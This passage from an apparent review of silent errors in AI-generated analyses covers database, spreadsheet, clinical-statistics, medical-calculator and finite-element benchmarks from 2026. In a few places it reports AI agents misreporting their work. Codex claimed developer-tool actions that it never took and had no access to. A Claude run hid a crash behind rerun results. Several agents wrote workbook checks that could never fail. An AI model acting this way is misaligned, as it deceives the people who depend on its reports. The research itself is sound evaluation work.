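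Scope errors probably persisted because they are usually consistent with the data. A filter for "Canada" passes the check even if the question was about the USA, and so does a calendar quarter when the company reports by fiscal quarter. To catch these errors, RADAR would have to interpret the question, which Yan and colleagues deliberately left to the language model.

The checks also account for only part of the drop in silent errors. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 when the researchers switched off the checks, and to 409 when they instead removed the component that finds relevant rows and passages before the analysis starts. Reading the sources properly therefore mattered at least as much as checking the operations.

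All the audited runs used one inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Running RADAR with it on the 104 KramaBench tasks cost $1.16. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-4.1-mini on KramaBench but reported only their scores, so the audit can't show how the mix of errors changes with a stronger model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, RADAR scored 0.738 on KramaBench, close to the 0.768 that human experts achieved.

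These tasks are also small by business standards. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 34 lines of code per solution and about 16 MB of data per task for KramaBench, and 85 lines and about 23 MB for DA-Code. Its own tasks, some of which use business data from the Chinese fintech company Ant Group, average 114 lines and 493 MB. A longer program has more steps at which rows can be dropped or duplicated, and a person can't check 493 MB by eye.

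### Supplying the missing definitions

Scope errors fall when the model receives the definitions it would otherwise have to guess. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs that answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Eurostat stores several measures in one dataset and labels them with short codes, so a program can easily select the total population instead of the labour force and still return a number.

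Necula ran each question three times under each of four conditions, for 90 runs per condition. The model received the question and the dataset's name, either alone or with a description of the dataset's codes and units. In two of the conditions, it could make up to three attempts if a program failed visibly.

| Condition | Programs that ran | Correct | Silently wrong | Silent errors among programs that ran |
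|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71 | 25 | 46 | 64.8% |
| With description | 69 | 46 | 23 | 33.3% |
| With description, retries and error messages | 90 | 69 | 21 | 23.3% |
| With description and retries, no error messages | 87 | 69 | 18 | 20.7% |

The description reduced wrong filters from 39 to 4, while RADAR had hardly any effect on scope errors. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that models often choose the wrong rows because they lack information that a check on the operation can't supply.

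Retries reduced silent errors much less than the percentages suggest. The number of silent errors fell only from 23 to 21 or 18, as expected, since a program that returned a wrong number did not trigger a retry. The rate fell mainly because more programs ran. Many of the programs that retries fixed had trivial faults. Of the 21 runs that failed visibly with a description and a single attempt, 15 failed because a safety checker blocked them from importing a standard Python module. The number of correct answers was 69 with or without error messages.

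A user might notice some of the silent errors because the output, such as a ranking, is badly structured. Excluding these errors, at least 59% of the programs that ran in the first condition returned a wrong number or unit, or used the wrong filter, compared with 13% to 19% in the other three conditions. The model ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so these rates may be higher than in normal use.

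Necula's first version of the experiment also shows that a benchmark can count right answers as wrong. The instructions didn't specify how to write the unit, and the grader accepted "million euro" but not Eurostat's code for it, `CP_MEUR`. The grader also required rankings to include a label that the instructions didn't mention. With the same model and questions, these omissions lowered the score in the condition with error messages by 23.4 percentage points.

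### What users report

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 3,037 public bug reports for the coding agents OpenAI Codex and Google Gemini-CLI and the agent-building toolkits LangChain and CrewAI. It selects 255 bugs that depended on the language model's output. Silent errors were the most common symptom (108 cases), followed by crashes (71), visible error messages (34), endless retries (33) and hangs (9).

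Few of these cases involve calculations. In one that doesn't, Codex reported that it had started an application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the log showed none of these actions.

The share of silent errors varied widely, from 56 of 82 bugs in Codex to 5 of 47 in LangChain, where most of the bugs were crashes. The researchers excluded crashes unrelated to the model's output, which raised the overall share to 42%. But users can only report failures they notice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one agent system, has the same limit, because its records contain only failures that were eventually detected.

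### Right answers from wrong calculations

The joined orders table gave the correct average from duplicated rows, so a test that compares only the final number would have missed the error. Dutta and Moharir, who found that 11 of 20 correct database answers came from faulty queries, propose auditing the computation as well as the answer. Before writing a query, the agent fills in an "execution contract", a structured record of the tables, join key, filters and grouping it intends to use. For revenue per customer, the contract also states that the query should divide total revenue by the number of distinct customers. A program can then check whether the query excludes trial accounts or divides by the right number.

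In Dutta and Moharir's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, 64 of the 100 queries written from a plain prompt ran but returned an answer that differed from the reference. When the model had to write a contract first, 24 answers were correct, but 11 of those queries failed the check on the computation. With a short summary in ordinary language instead, 22 answers were correct and 13 of those queries failed the check. The differences between the contract and summary results are small enough that they could be due to chance. The check also compares each query with a reference version, so it may have rejected some valid alternatives.

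A contract is therefore more useful as a record for a reviewer than as a way to make the model more accurate. It can also omit information needed to catch an error. Dutta and Moharir's example contract includes the join key but not how often a key may occur in each table, so the query that returned $800 would comply with a contract of that form.

Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench*, describe a finance case in which inspecting the calculation caught an error. A Claude agent had to add up four quarters of a company's results, but the window in its formula was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so similar that the answer still matched the expected value. A second language model, grading the workbook, read the formulas and marked the calculation as wrong. If the quarterly figures had varied more, the same formula would have given a wrong total.

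### Benchmarks for finance workbooks

Most of the errors above can also occur in spreadsheets, because a spreadsheet is a program whose formulas read data and calculate results. Several benchmarks published in 2026 test language models on spreadsheets, but they measure different abilities. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about the holdings of private-equity funds, which buy stakes in companies. Yen and colleagues had agents build entire workbooks, and *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder version of that test, MBABench-2.0. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) required written answers about existing workbooks.

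| Benchmark | Who wrote the tasks | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinSheet-Bench, March 2026 | Researchers, using the layouts of eight real files with invented values | Fixed rules, with language models for about half the answers | 82.4% of questions (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| MBABench, May 2026, updated in August | Modelling competitions and a training company | A language model with a list of criteria | 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks, 72.6 on medium-hard ones |
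| MBABench-2.0, October 2026 | Finance experts | Exact comparison for the numbers, mostly a language model for the rest | 16% of tasks (GPT-6 Astra in Codex) |
| GDP.xlsx, September 2026 | Professionals in 13 fields | A language model, with every criterion required | 38.3% of attempts (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Some of these scores combine wrong numbers with poor layout, and others combine wrong numbers with missing items. The scores therefore can't be compared with one another, and none of them is a rate of silent errors.

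FinSheet-Bench measures wrong answers most directly, but the models received each spreadsheet as plain text and worked out the answers without writing or running any code. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, correctly answered 93.6% of simple lookups, 76.2% of questions about sums, averages and the like, and 66.7% of counting questions. They scored 33.3% on a question about medians. All three models are now several versions old.

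Code would remove much of that arithmetic difficulty, and Ravnik and colleagues suggest using models to extract the values and ordinary programs to calculate with them. But code wouldn't prevent errors in choosing rows. Counting the companies in each fund was hard, probably because the text version had lost the colours and borders that separate one fund from the next. If a program assigns a company to the wrong fund, the averages for both funds will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

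The grading was also lenient. It allowed for rounding by accepting numbers within 5% of the right answer, so an error as large as Aave's 2.85% would have passed.

The original MBABench provides less evidence about wrong numbers, because its score combines accuracy with the quality of the formulas and the formatting. The leading agents ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 judgements. Yen and colleagues also noticed that some agents calculated results elsewhere and pasted the numbers into the workbook instead of writing formulas. The pasted numbers were usually right. But a pasted result does not update if someone later changes the growth rate, so it can become wrong without any error message.

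*BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) tests models on building, editing and answering questions about finance workbooks. Its 131 tasks have 3,225 grading criteria, and even frontier models scored below 50% on average, though that average doesn't separate wrong numbers from other faults. *Finch* (2025) and *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) use real business data, including, in *Finch*, files from the collapsed energy company Enron.

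### Why the numbers were wrong

MBABench-2.0 measures numerical errors most clearly because it grades them separately. Its 101 tasks require complete financial models, the largest of which would take an experienced analyst about 33 hours. An agent gets credit for accuracy only if it answers every numerical question in a task correctly. The most accurate agent did so on 59% of tasks of medium or greater difficulty and 45% of the hardest.

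A single mistake is enough to fail a task, so the 41% failure rate isn't the share of numbers that were wrong. One task, a daily model of a company over ten years, has 130 questions. An agent that got each one right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all 130 correctly in about half of its attempts. Real errors aren't independent, because one wrong cash balance carries over to every later day, so a failed task may contain one mistake or hundreds of wrong cells.

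Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt that failed on accuracy and assigned it a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Compared a profit that included other operating income with a budget that left it out |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Left the answer cells blank, or produced formulas that showed an error |
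| Faulty implementation | 11% | Modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product grow past 100% |

Users can see most of the technical failures, which appear as a blank cell or an error code. The remaining failures, 85% of the total, generally produced ordinary-looking numbers. The salary mistake is a factor-of-two error, and the missing loan payment is an aggregation error. The customer share broke an obvious invariant and made a market look about 50 times too large.

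Better models made far fewer mistakes in building and delivering workbooks, but they misread instructions and misjudged standard practice at least as often as weaker ones. Among Claude and GPT agents, these misreadings and misjudgments accounted for 85% of inaccurate attempts, and failures in building or delivering the workbook accounted for 13%. For Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. If that pattern continues, a growing share of errors will be silent, even as the total falls.

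Some of these mistakes are too small to look suspicious. Excel's `NPV` function converts future cash flows into their value today. In the ten-year task, it gave the company's value on 31 December 2026 instead of the required date, 20 July 2027. At a discount rate of 10% a year, leaving out those 201 days makes the value about 5% too low, which would pass almost any range check for company values.

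A total can also be right when its parts are wrong. A cost of $100 a day should come to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. Dividing the yearly $36,500 by twelve gives $3,041.67 for every month. The months still add up to the correct yearly total, so the usual check that subtotals match the total would pass.

Different agents also made the same mistake. When a question asked how much cash had come from issuing shares, seven agents gave the balance of share capital, 933.6 million, instead of the change in that balance, 26.4 million. Comparing their answers would not have revealed the error, because all seven agreed on a number about 35 times the correct figure.

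The agents often added checks to their workbooks, but many of these could not have found an error. GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. A workbook by Grok 4.6 showed "OK" unless one of its checks returned "FAIL", so it still showed "OK" if a check broke and returned `#VALUE!`. Dozens of workbooks by several agents had a similar fault.

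The headline score of 16% mostly reflects problems other than inaccuracy. To pass, a workbook had to be accurate and also meet nearly all of 128 further criteria, such as clear labels and formulas that a reviewer can follow. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Cowork application, was the only agent to answer all 130 questions in the ten-year task. It still failed because it fixed the dates and length of the forecast in ways that made the workbook hard to reuse. The benchmark has no human comparison, so it can't show whether analysts, who also make many spreadsheet errors, would do better.

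### Omissions and the choice of tasks in GDP.xlsx

Only 6 of the 70 tasks in GDP.xlsx are about finance. The others come from fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and construction. A typical request is short and doesn't tell the agent where to look in the workbook. The agent can run code on the file for up to an hour, but the grader sees only its written answer, which has to satisfy every criterion. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 29.1%.

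In all four failed attempts that Garre and colleagues analyse, the agent missed something in the file rather than making an arithmetic error. Asked which rental agreements had discounts ending or a usable break clause, Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of the nine. The three it missed qualified only through a break clause and were on another tab, where a filter hid one of them. GPT-6 Astra found only three of the eight codes that a medical dataset used for housebound patients.

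These answers are incomplete lists, which can easily lead to wrong numbers. If an analyst used the three codes to count housebound patients, the program would run normally but leave out anyone recorded only under the other five. A spot check of the included rows would not reveal this aggregation error, because every patient counted would be a correct match.

The scores are low partly because each professional started from a workflow in which AI models had already failed, so the benchmark contains few examples of work that models handle well. Suppose models fail on 10 of an office's 100 workflows, and the benchmark tasks cover only those 10. A newer model that passes 38% of those tasks and handles the other 90 workflows would succeed on about 94 of the 100, but its benchmark score would be 38%.

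The same choice can also affect the ranking of models. If most of the authors used one company's models, the tasks would concentrate on those models' weaknesses and might miss those of competing models. Some of the original failures may also have been due to chance, so even an unchanged model could score above zero on a second attempt. Estimating how often models fail in ordinary work would require a random sample of workflows, including successful ones that people have forgotten.

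## Experiments on medical calculators and clinical statistics

When a medical study's data and code are public, researchers can test an AI system by having it repeat the analysis and comparing its numbers with the published ones. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, by Wu, Fu and colleagues, reported such a test in September 2026. The original study, published in 2021, covered 7,802 eyes treated over 12 years at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Doctors gave repeated drug injections for a form of macular degeneration in which abnormal blood vessels damage the central retina.

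### Repeating the Moorfields analysis

The original study measured vision by the number of letters a patient could read on a chart. It estimated how long an eye took to reach 70 letters (roughly 20/40 vision), how long it stayed at that level, and how long it took to fall to 35 letters.

Between February and July 2026, Wu and colleagues gave the data to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three of Anthropic's products, Chat, Code and Cowork. Chat can't run programs on the user's files by itself. Code writes and runs programs on the user's computer, and Cowork works more independently and may choose its own programming language. In nine of the 27 runs, the model only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received the three outcomes, wrote its own statistical plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it received a detailed plan based on the original paper's methods. Of the 18 runs that analysed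 the data, 17 finished.

The most important statistics for the comparison are the hazard ratio and concordance. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which an event happens in two groups, so a ratio of 1.43 means the rate is 43% higher in one group than in the other. Concordance is the share of pairs of eyes that a model ranks in the right order by how soon the event happens. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

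The table shows the results for time to 70 letters. The hazard ratio compares eyes whose vision differed by five letters at the start, except where marked.

| Plan | Run | Eyes analysed | Hazard ratio | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Model's own | Chat 1 | 5,794 | Crashed | 0.700 after a rerun |
| Model's own | Chat 2 and 3 | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter | 0.749 |
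| Model's own | Code 1, 2 and 3 | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter | 0.749 |
| Model's own | Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.427 | Not given |
| Model's own | Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| Model's own | Cowork 3 | 5,794 | 1.427 | Not given |
| Supplied | Chat 1 | 5,978 | 1.260 | Not given |
| Supplied | Chat 2 | 5,978 | 1.219 | Not given |
| Supplied | Chat 3 | 5,978 | About 1.430 | Not given |
| Supplied | Code 1 | 5,978 | 1.264 | Not given |
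| Supplied | Code 2 | 5,978 | 1.436 | 0.753 |
| Supplied | Code 3 | 5,978 | About 1.430 | Not given |
| Supplied | Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.433 | Not given |
| Supplied | Cowork 2 | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |
| Supplied | Cowork 3 | Failed | | |

All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plan left out 184 eyes because their code used a strict inequality, which excluded values equal to the limit that the original had included. One Cowork run arrived at the same wrong total. The error hardly affected the other results. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, so comparing it with the published figure would not have revealed the missing eyes.

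Five of those runs also reported the hazard ratio per letter instead of per five letters, the usual scale. Hazard ratios multiply, so 1.075 per letter is 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44 per five letters, which agrees with the original. The number is correct, but a doctor who assumes the usual scale would read a 43% difference as 7.5%. Checking the concordance wouldn't reveal this unit error, because rescaling a variable doesn't change the order in which the model ranks the eyes.

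The supplied plan fixed the missing eyes in all but one of the completed runs, because it spelled out who was eligible. It also included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the formula for the hazard ratio, with an explanation, but all eight completed runs put that number in. Four of them returned hazard ratios between 1.22 and 1.26, which roughly halves the difference between the eyes. The other four stayed within 0.01 of the original, so the extra variable can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues describe this error inconsistently. In their text they treat the injection count as excluded, but in a note to their results they treat it as a required variable that the model should have updated over time.

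One run with the supplied plan used Python, rather than R as in the original, and divided each eye's follow-up into too many intervals. It produced 83,088 rows of data, compared with 35,949 in the original, and a concordance of 0.867 instead of 0.749. Higher concordance normally means a better model, so a researcher would have little reason to question the result. The row count was the clearest sign of the error, but only someone who knew roughly how many rows to expect would have noticed it.

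The same run also reversed a clinical finding, with eyes that had better vision at the start keeping 70 letters for a shorter time. This was described in its summary as paradoxical but presented confidently as a result. A doctor would probably have suspected a mistake in the code. In another run, eyes reached 70 letters sooner on the drug aflibercept, although the original study had found no difference between drugs. That run's hazard ratio for starting vision was almost exactly right, so one accurate number did not guarantee that the others were accurate. Of the 17 written summaries, Wu and colleagues found 8 fully satisfactory, 7 with minor issues and these 2 with clinically meaningful errors.

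### Good plans and repeated runs

The quality of the model's plan did not predict the quality of its code. The two best plans came from the first Chat run and the second Cowork run. The Chat plan specified that vision should enter the analysis as a number, in steps of five letters, but the code sorted vision into categories and crashed. The model then fixed the code and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. The Cowork plan excluded the injection count, but the code included it and produced a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan, from the first Cowork run, led to the right number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427.

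Nine plans are too few to establish that planning and coding ability are unrelated. But a model can write a good plan and then depart from it, because the plan is ordinary text and nothing forces the code to match it. A formula with an extra variable still runs. Wu and colleagues suggest that models are more reliable at including what a description mentions than at omitting what it says to leave out. The "execution contract" that Dutta and Moharir propose for database queries could help, because a program could compare the variables in the formula with a list in the plan.

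Repeating a run did not expose the missing eyes because the model usually interpreted the same vague criteria the same way, even in a fresh session. If it chose the strict inequality 95% of the time, three runs would all make the mistake 86% of the time (0.95³), and a majority vote would make it more than 99% of the time. A second programmer who rewrites the analysis independently, as is common in clinical trials, might interpret the criteria differently.

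Repeating the analysis was more useful for the hazard ratio. The three Code runs with the supplied plan returned 1.264, 1.436 and about 1.430, so comparing them would have shown that something was wrong, but not necessarily which result to trust. In Chat, two of the three runs were well below the original, so a majority vote would have favoured the wrong results.

The model could also have compared its results with the published ones. When Wu and colleagues asked it about the study in separate sessions without the data, it gave the correct number of eyes, 5,978, and a hazard ratio of 1.43, possibly with the help of a web search. During the analysis, it reported whatever its code had produced, which suggests it was not simply copying remembered results. Such copying would have invalidated the experiment. A new study has no published result to compare with, so the missing eyes would be harder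 to find.

The original analysis is also an imperfect benchmark. It treated two eyes of the same patient as if they came from different people, which usually makes results look more certain than they are. Several of its variables also violated the assumption that a hazard ratio stays constant over time. None of the AI runs tested that assumption, and only one mentioned it. When the researchers later asked for such checks, the model ran them in 17 of 18 cases.

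The study tested one Sonnet model on one dataset that people had already cleaned, and Anthropic has since released newer Sonnet models, so the error rates may not apply to other work. But most of the model's errors would be hard to notice in any analysis without a published answer to compare against.

### What the low calculator scores measured

Medical calculators turn a few values from a patient's record into a result, such as an estimate of kidney function. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 1,047 questions, each with a patient note and a request for the result of one of 55 common calculators. Answers from equations had to be within 5% of the reference value, while dates and point-system scores had to match exactly. GPT-4 answered 20.8% correctly when it had to reply at once, 37.9% when it could reason step by step, and 50.9% when it also saw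 a worked example for the same calculator.

Later models did not seem much better. On Stanford's public leaderboard, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for the best score on a revised version of the benchmark, at 34.8%. A reader could easily conclude that AI systems get two thirds of medical calculations wrong.

That conclusion would be misleading, because the models had to recall each formula from memory and do the arithmetic without running a program, whereas doctors look up a calculator and enter the values. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, the audit mentioned earlier, gives the example of GLM-4.7, which calculated 0.9938⁵³ as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. Python would have returned the right value. Some formulas also exist in several versions, and a model that recalls a different version from the one the benchmark uses is marked wrong.

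The audit then added each calculator's formula and expected units to the prompts for two mid-range models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GLM-4.6V's score rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 questions, and GLM-4.7's rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275. Adding detailed instructions on how to extract the values and calculate the result made little further difference. Both models could run Python, and GLM-4.6V may have done so even without the formula, so the size of its improvement is uncertain.

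GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model that could search the web and use other tools, correctly answered 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still failed with the detailed instructions. The audit attributes 19 of the other 58 failures to faults in the benchmark, 10 to ambiguous questions and 29 to the model. From these figures it estimates that GPT-5.2-Thinking could reach 95% to 97% on the whole benchmark. This estimate is an upper bound, because it assumes that GPT-5.2-Thinking would correctly answer all 902 questions that GLM-4.6V had got right, and it was not tested on those.

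Giving a model a formula also passes on any error in it. The benchmark's kidney-function code uses a wrong constant for men, so a model that followed the code exactly would repeat the error, and the original answer key would mark its answers as correct.

*From Scores to Steps* tested code more directly. Its system looks up the relevant formula, has a language model write it as a Python program, and runs the program. An answer counted as correct only if the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final result were all correct. On questions that use an equation, GPT-4o's score rose from 43.9% with step-by-step reasoning to 64.4% with the retrieved formula and code. The score of Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, rose from 2.2% to 68.4%.

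Code was less helpful for calculators that add up points. On these, GPT-4o scored 51.0% with the formula and code but 62.2% with a worked example and no code. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding whether to award a point can require clinical judgement. For example, a liver score gives points for ascites (fluid in the abdomen), and the model has to determine whether "trace ascites" counts. If it gets this wrong, the program will still run and return a score in the valid range.

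Without code, GPT-4o scored 62.7% when only the final answer counted and 43.6% under the stricter grading, which checked every step. As with the database queries in the previous section, some right answers came from wrong calculations. Part of the drop also came from the new method's error margin, which was much narrower than the earlier 5%. A language model did the grading, and the researchers compared its judgements with human experts' on a sample of 46 questions.

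A program can use the wrong input even when its formula and arithmetic are correct. One note in the benchmark describes a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit in July and 2.0 when he arrived at an emergency department in August. The question required the August value, but GLM-4.7 used the July one. Creatinine is in the denominator of the formula, so using the July value doubled the estimate of the patient's kidney function, from about 30 mL per minute to 61. A range check would not catch the error because both estimates are plausible, but many drugs require a lower dose at 30 than at 61.

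Studies in which a chatbot states a dose directly do not test generated code, so there is no program to inspect or run again. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of six chatbots on antibiotic doses for patients with kidney failure between July and September 2025. Agreement with doses from the medical literature ranged from 28% for Google Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a service built for clinicians. In one answer, Claude converted a daily dose for a 10 kg child to 13–17 mg per kg per hour when the correct figure was 1.3–1.7. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* (Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 after giving it a hospital's rules for adjusting a transplant drug. GPT-4 followed the rules in 72.9% of simulated cases, and in 91.7% after the researchers wrote a stricter prompt.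 The rules are a short list of thresholds and percentages, so an ordinary program could apply them the same way every time. Older results are worse, but the models tested are now far out of date. *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (Suppan, Fubini and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2024, ChatGPT-4.0 exceeded the maximum safe dose of local anaesthetic in nine of ten cases.

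### Errors in the answer key

MedCalc-Bench marked some correct model answers as wrong because its answer key contained errors. GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from many of the patient notes, Python programs then calculated the results, and both steps introduced mistakes. The benchmark's developers wrote the calculation rules themselves, so the faults in those programs are not examples of errors in AI-generated code.

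*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* compared all 55 programs with medical publications and guidelines, using tests, manual review and language models. In addition to the wrong fentanyl factor and reversed insulin-resistance conversion described earlier, it found programs that left out points. The misspelled key `liver_diease` removed the liver points from the Charlson index, which estimates how a patient's other illnesses affect survival. In APACHE II, a score for intensive care, two parts of the program used different names for the same condition, so patients never received the points for chronic illness. These faults are easy to miss because the resulting scores are still within the possible range.

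Another fault was a pair of transposed digits. Child-Pugh, a score for the severity of liver disease, uses the level of bilirubin in the blood, and converting that level between units requires bilirubin's molecular weight. The program used 548.66 instead of 584.66, which makes a value converted from µmol/L to mg/dL 6% too low. This usually doesn't change the score, because Child-Pugh only distinguishes broad ranges. But a patient with 36 µmol/L has 2.10 mg/dL and should get two points for bilirubin. The faulty conversion gives 1.98 mg/dL, which is below the threshold of 2, so the patient gets only one point.

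Some items on the audit's list are not silent errors. A broken file path would stop a program visibly, and replacing one version of a liver score with a newer one is partly a choice about which guideline to follow. The choice of guideline can change a result greatly. Under older US guidance, 80 mg of methadone a day is equivalent to 960 mg of morphine, but only 376 mg under current guidance. Some US states still publish the older conversion factors.

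The second audit, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025), checked the answers themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each one from the patient note, with access to web search and Python but not to the original answer. The researchers ran every question five times and generally kept a result only if at least four runs agreed. This produced new answers for 887 of the 1,047 questions. In 220 cases the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the model concluded that the note didn't allow a valid answer. Together, these cases make up 27% of the benchmark.

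One of the faulty answers came from a note that gave a patient's haemoglobin as 17.1 g/dL but did not mention albumin, another blood protein. GPT-4 had recorded 17.1 as the albumin level, which is impossible in a living person. The program used it to correct the anion gap, a measure of excess acid in the blood, and turned an uncorrected value of 30 into −2.75. This wrongly suggested that the patient, who had severe acidosis, had no excess acid. A range check on albumin would have caught the error before the calculation. Medical professionals had reviewed the extracted values but evidently missed this one.

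In another case, the task was to correct a sodium level for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The program applied the correction anyway and changed the sodium from 141 to 139.4 mEq/L. Both values are normal, so a range check would not have caught the error. The arithmetic was correct, but the formula does not apply to patients with low blood sugar.

Three physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the disputed questions, with one physician per question. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. The researchers deliberately chose questions with large disagreements, so these figures don't describe the whole benchmark. They do suggest that some of the disputed original answers were acceptable. If the original answer were acceptable for the same share of all 286 disputed questions, about 22% of the benchmark would be wrong instead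 of 27%. But there may be more errors among the 160 questions on which the five runs failed to agree. Ye and colleagues also note that five runs of one model can all make the same mistake, as the Moorfields runs did.

Four frontier models tested in February 2026 scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher on the 887 questions when graded against the corrected answers rather than the original ones. Part of that gain may come from errors that these models share with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote most of the corrected answers.

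Scores also depend on which version of the benchmark a company uses. The benchmark has been revised several times since November 2025, and one revision replaced about 70% of the test questions and answers. When Ye and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Python, it scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on that revision. The 18-point gap can't be attributed to correcting wrong answers in the benchmark alone, because most of the questions changed as well. Anthropic had reported 54.4% for the same model without naming the version.

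Wrong reference answers do more damage when developers use them for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question many times and receives a reward when its answer matches the reference, so training on a wrong reference rewards the error. To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions with the same settings, using the original answers for one copy and the new answers for the other.

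Both copies started at 28% on the 50 questions that the physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy with the new answers averaged 51.9% and the copy with the original answers 38.4%, a difference of 13.5 points. Both improved, so training on even a faulty answer key helped. The gap is large partly because the 50 questions were among those with the most disputed answers. On all 887 questions, it was 8.7 points. That comparison favours the copy trained on the new answers, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced most of the answers used for grading. On three other medical tests, including two revisions of MedCalc-Bench, the difference was about one point.

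## Experiments on engineering and simulation code

Engineers use finite element analysis, the method behind the Sleipner A design, to calculate how a structure bends, vibrates or breaks. A program divides the structure into small pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. For each element, it sets up equations that relate the forces on the nodes to how far the nodes move. Neighbouring elements share nodes, so the program has to solve all the equations together, and there may be millions of them. The output is a list of displacements and stresses. A mistake in one formula usually changes these numbers without stopping the program.

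### Seventeen finite element tasks

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026), a study mainly from Boston University, tested 15 language models on 17 finite element tasks, with five trials per task. Each task was to write one Python function, such as one that calculates the bending of a thin plate or the stress in a metal bar stretched too far to spring back. The task descriptions specified the inputs, outputs, node numbering and numerical method, so they left much less to guess than the business and clinical requests described earlier. An attempt counted as correct only if its results matched those of a reference program on every test input.

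In the first part of the study, each model wrote the function in a single pass, without running it. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of attempts correct. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both reached 82.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last with 32.9%.

Nearly a third of the failures came from two tasks that depend on the same formulas, the shape functions of the Specht triangle. This triangle is a type of element for thin plates, and its shape functions estimate the deflection inside it from values at its corners. The models wrote these functions correctly in only 4 of 75 attempts. When the plate-bending task provided working code for the shape functions and the models had to write everything else, 53 of 75 attempts succeeded. When they had to write the shape functions too, only 6 succeeded, and Fable 5.1 went from five successes in five trials to none. The medical calculator scores rose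 similarly when models received the formula.

Hamdi and colleagues also asked the models to write tests for each task. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected programs with known faults. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 82.6%, while Fable 5.1, the best at writing the code, scored 49.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna did better on tests (74.3%) than on code (54.1%). A model's success at writing correct programs therefore does not reliably predict how well it detects faulty ones.

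### Right once or right every time

In the second part of the study, six of the models worked as agents in two set-ups. SimpleAgent could only run Python and submit a function, while OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, had access to files, a command line and the web.

Two measures describe the results. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct, and Pass³ is the chance that all three are. If c of n trials on a task succeed, the estimates are

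Pass@3 = 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)

Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3)

where C(a, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from a. Suppose three of five trials succeed. There are ten ways to choose three trials from five. Only two trials failed, so every group of three includes at least one success, and Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten groups consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%. The same five trials therefore give scores of 100% and 10%, although the plain success rate is 60%.

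The table shows both measures, averaged over the 17 tasks.

| Model | Pass@3, single pass | Pass@3, SimpleAgent | Pass³, single pass | Pass³, SimpleAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% | 85.3% | 52.4% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8% | 85.3% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2% | 78.2% | 42.9% | 41.2% |
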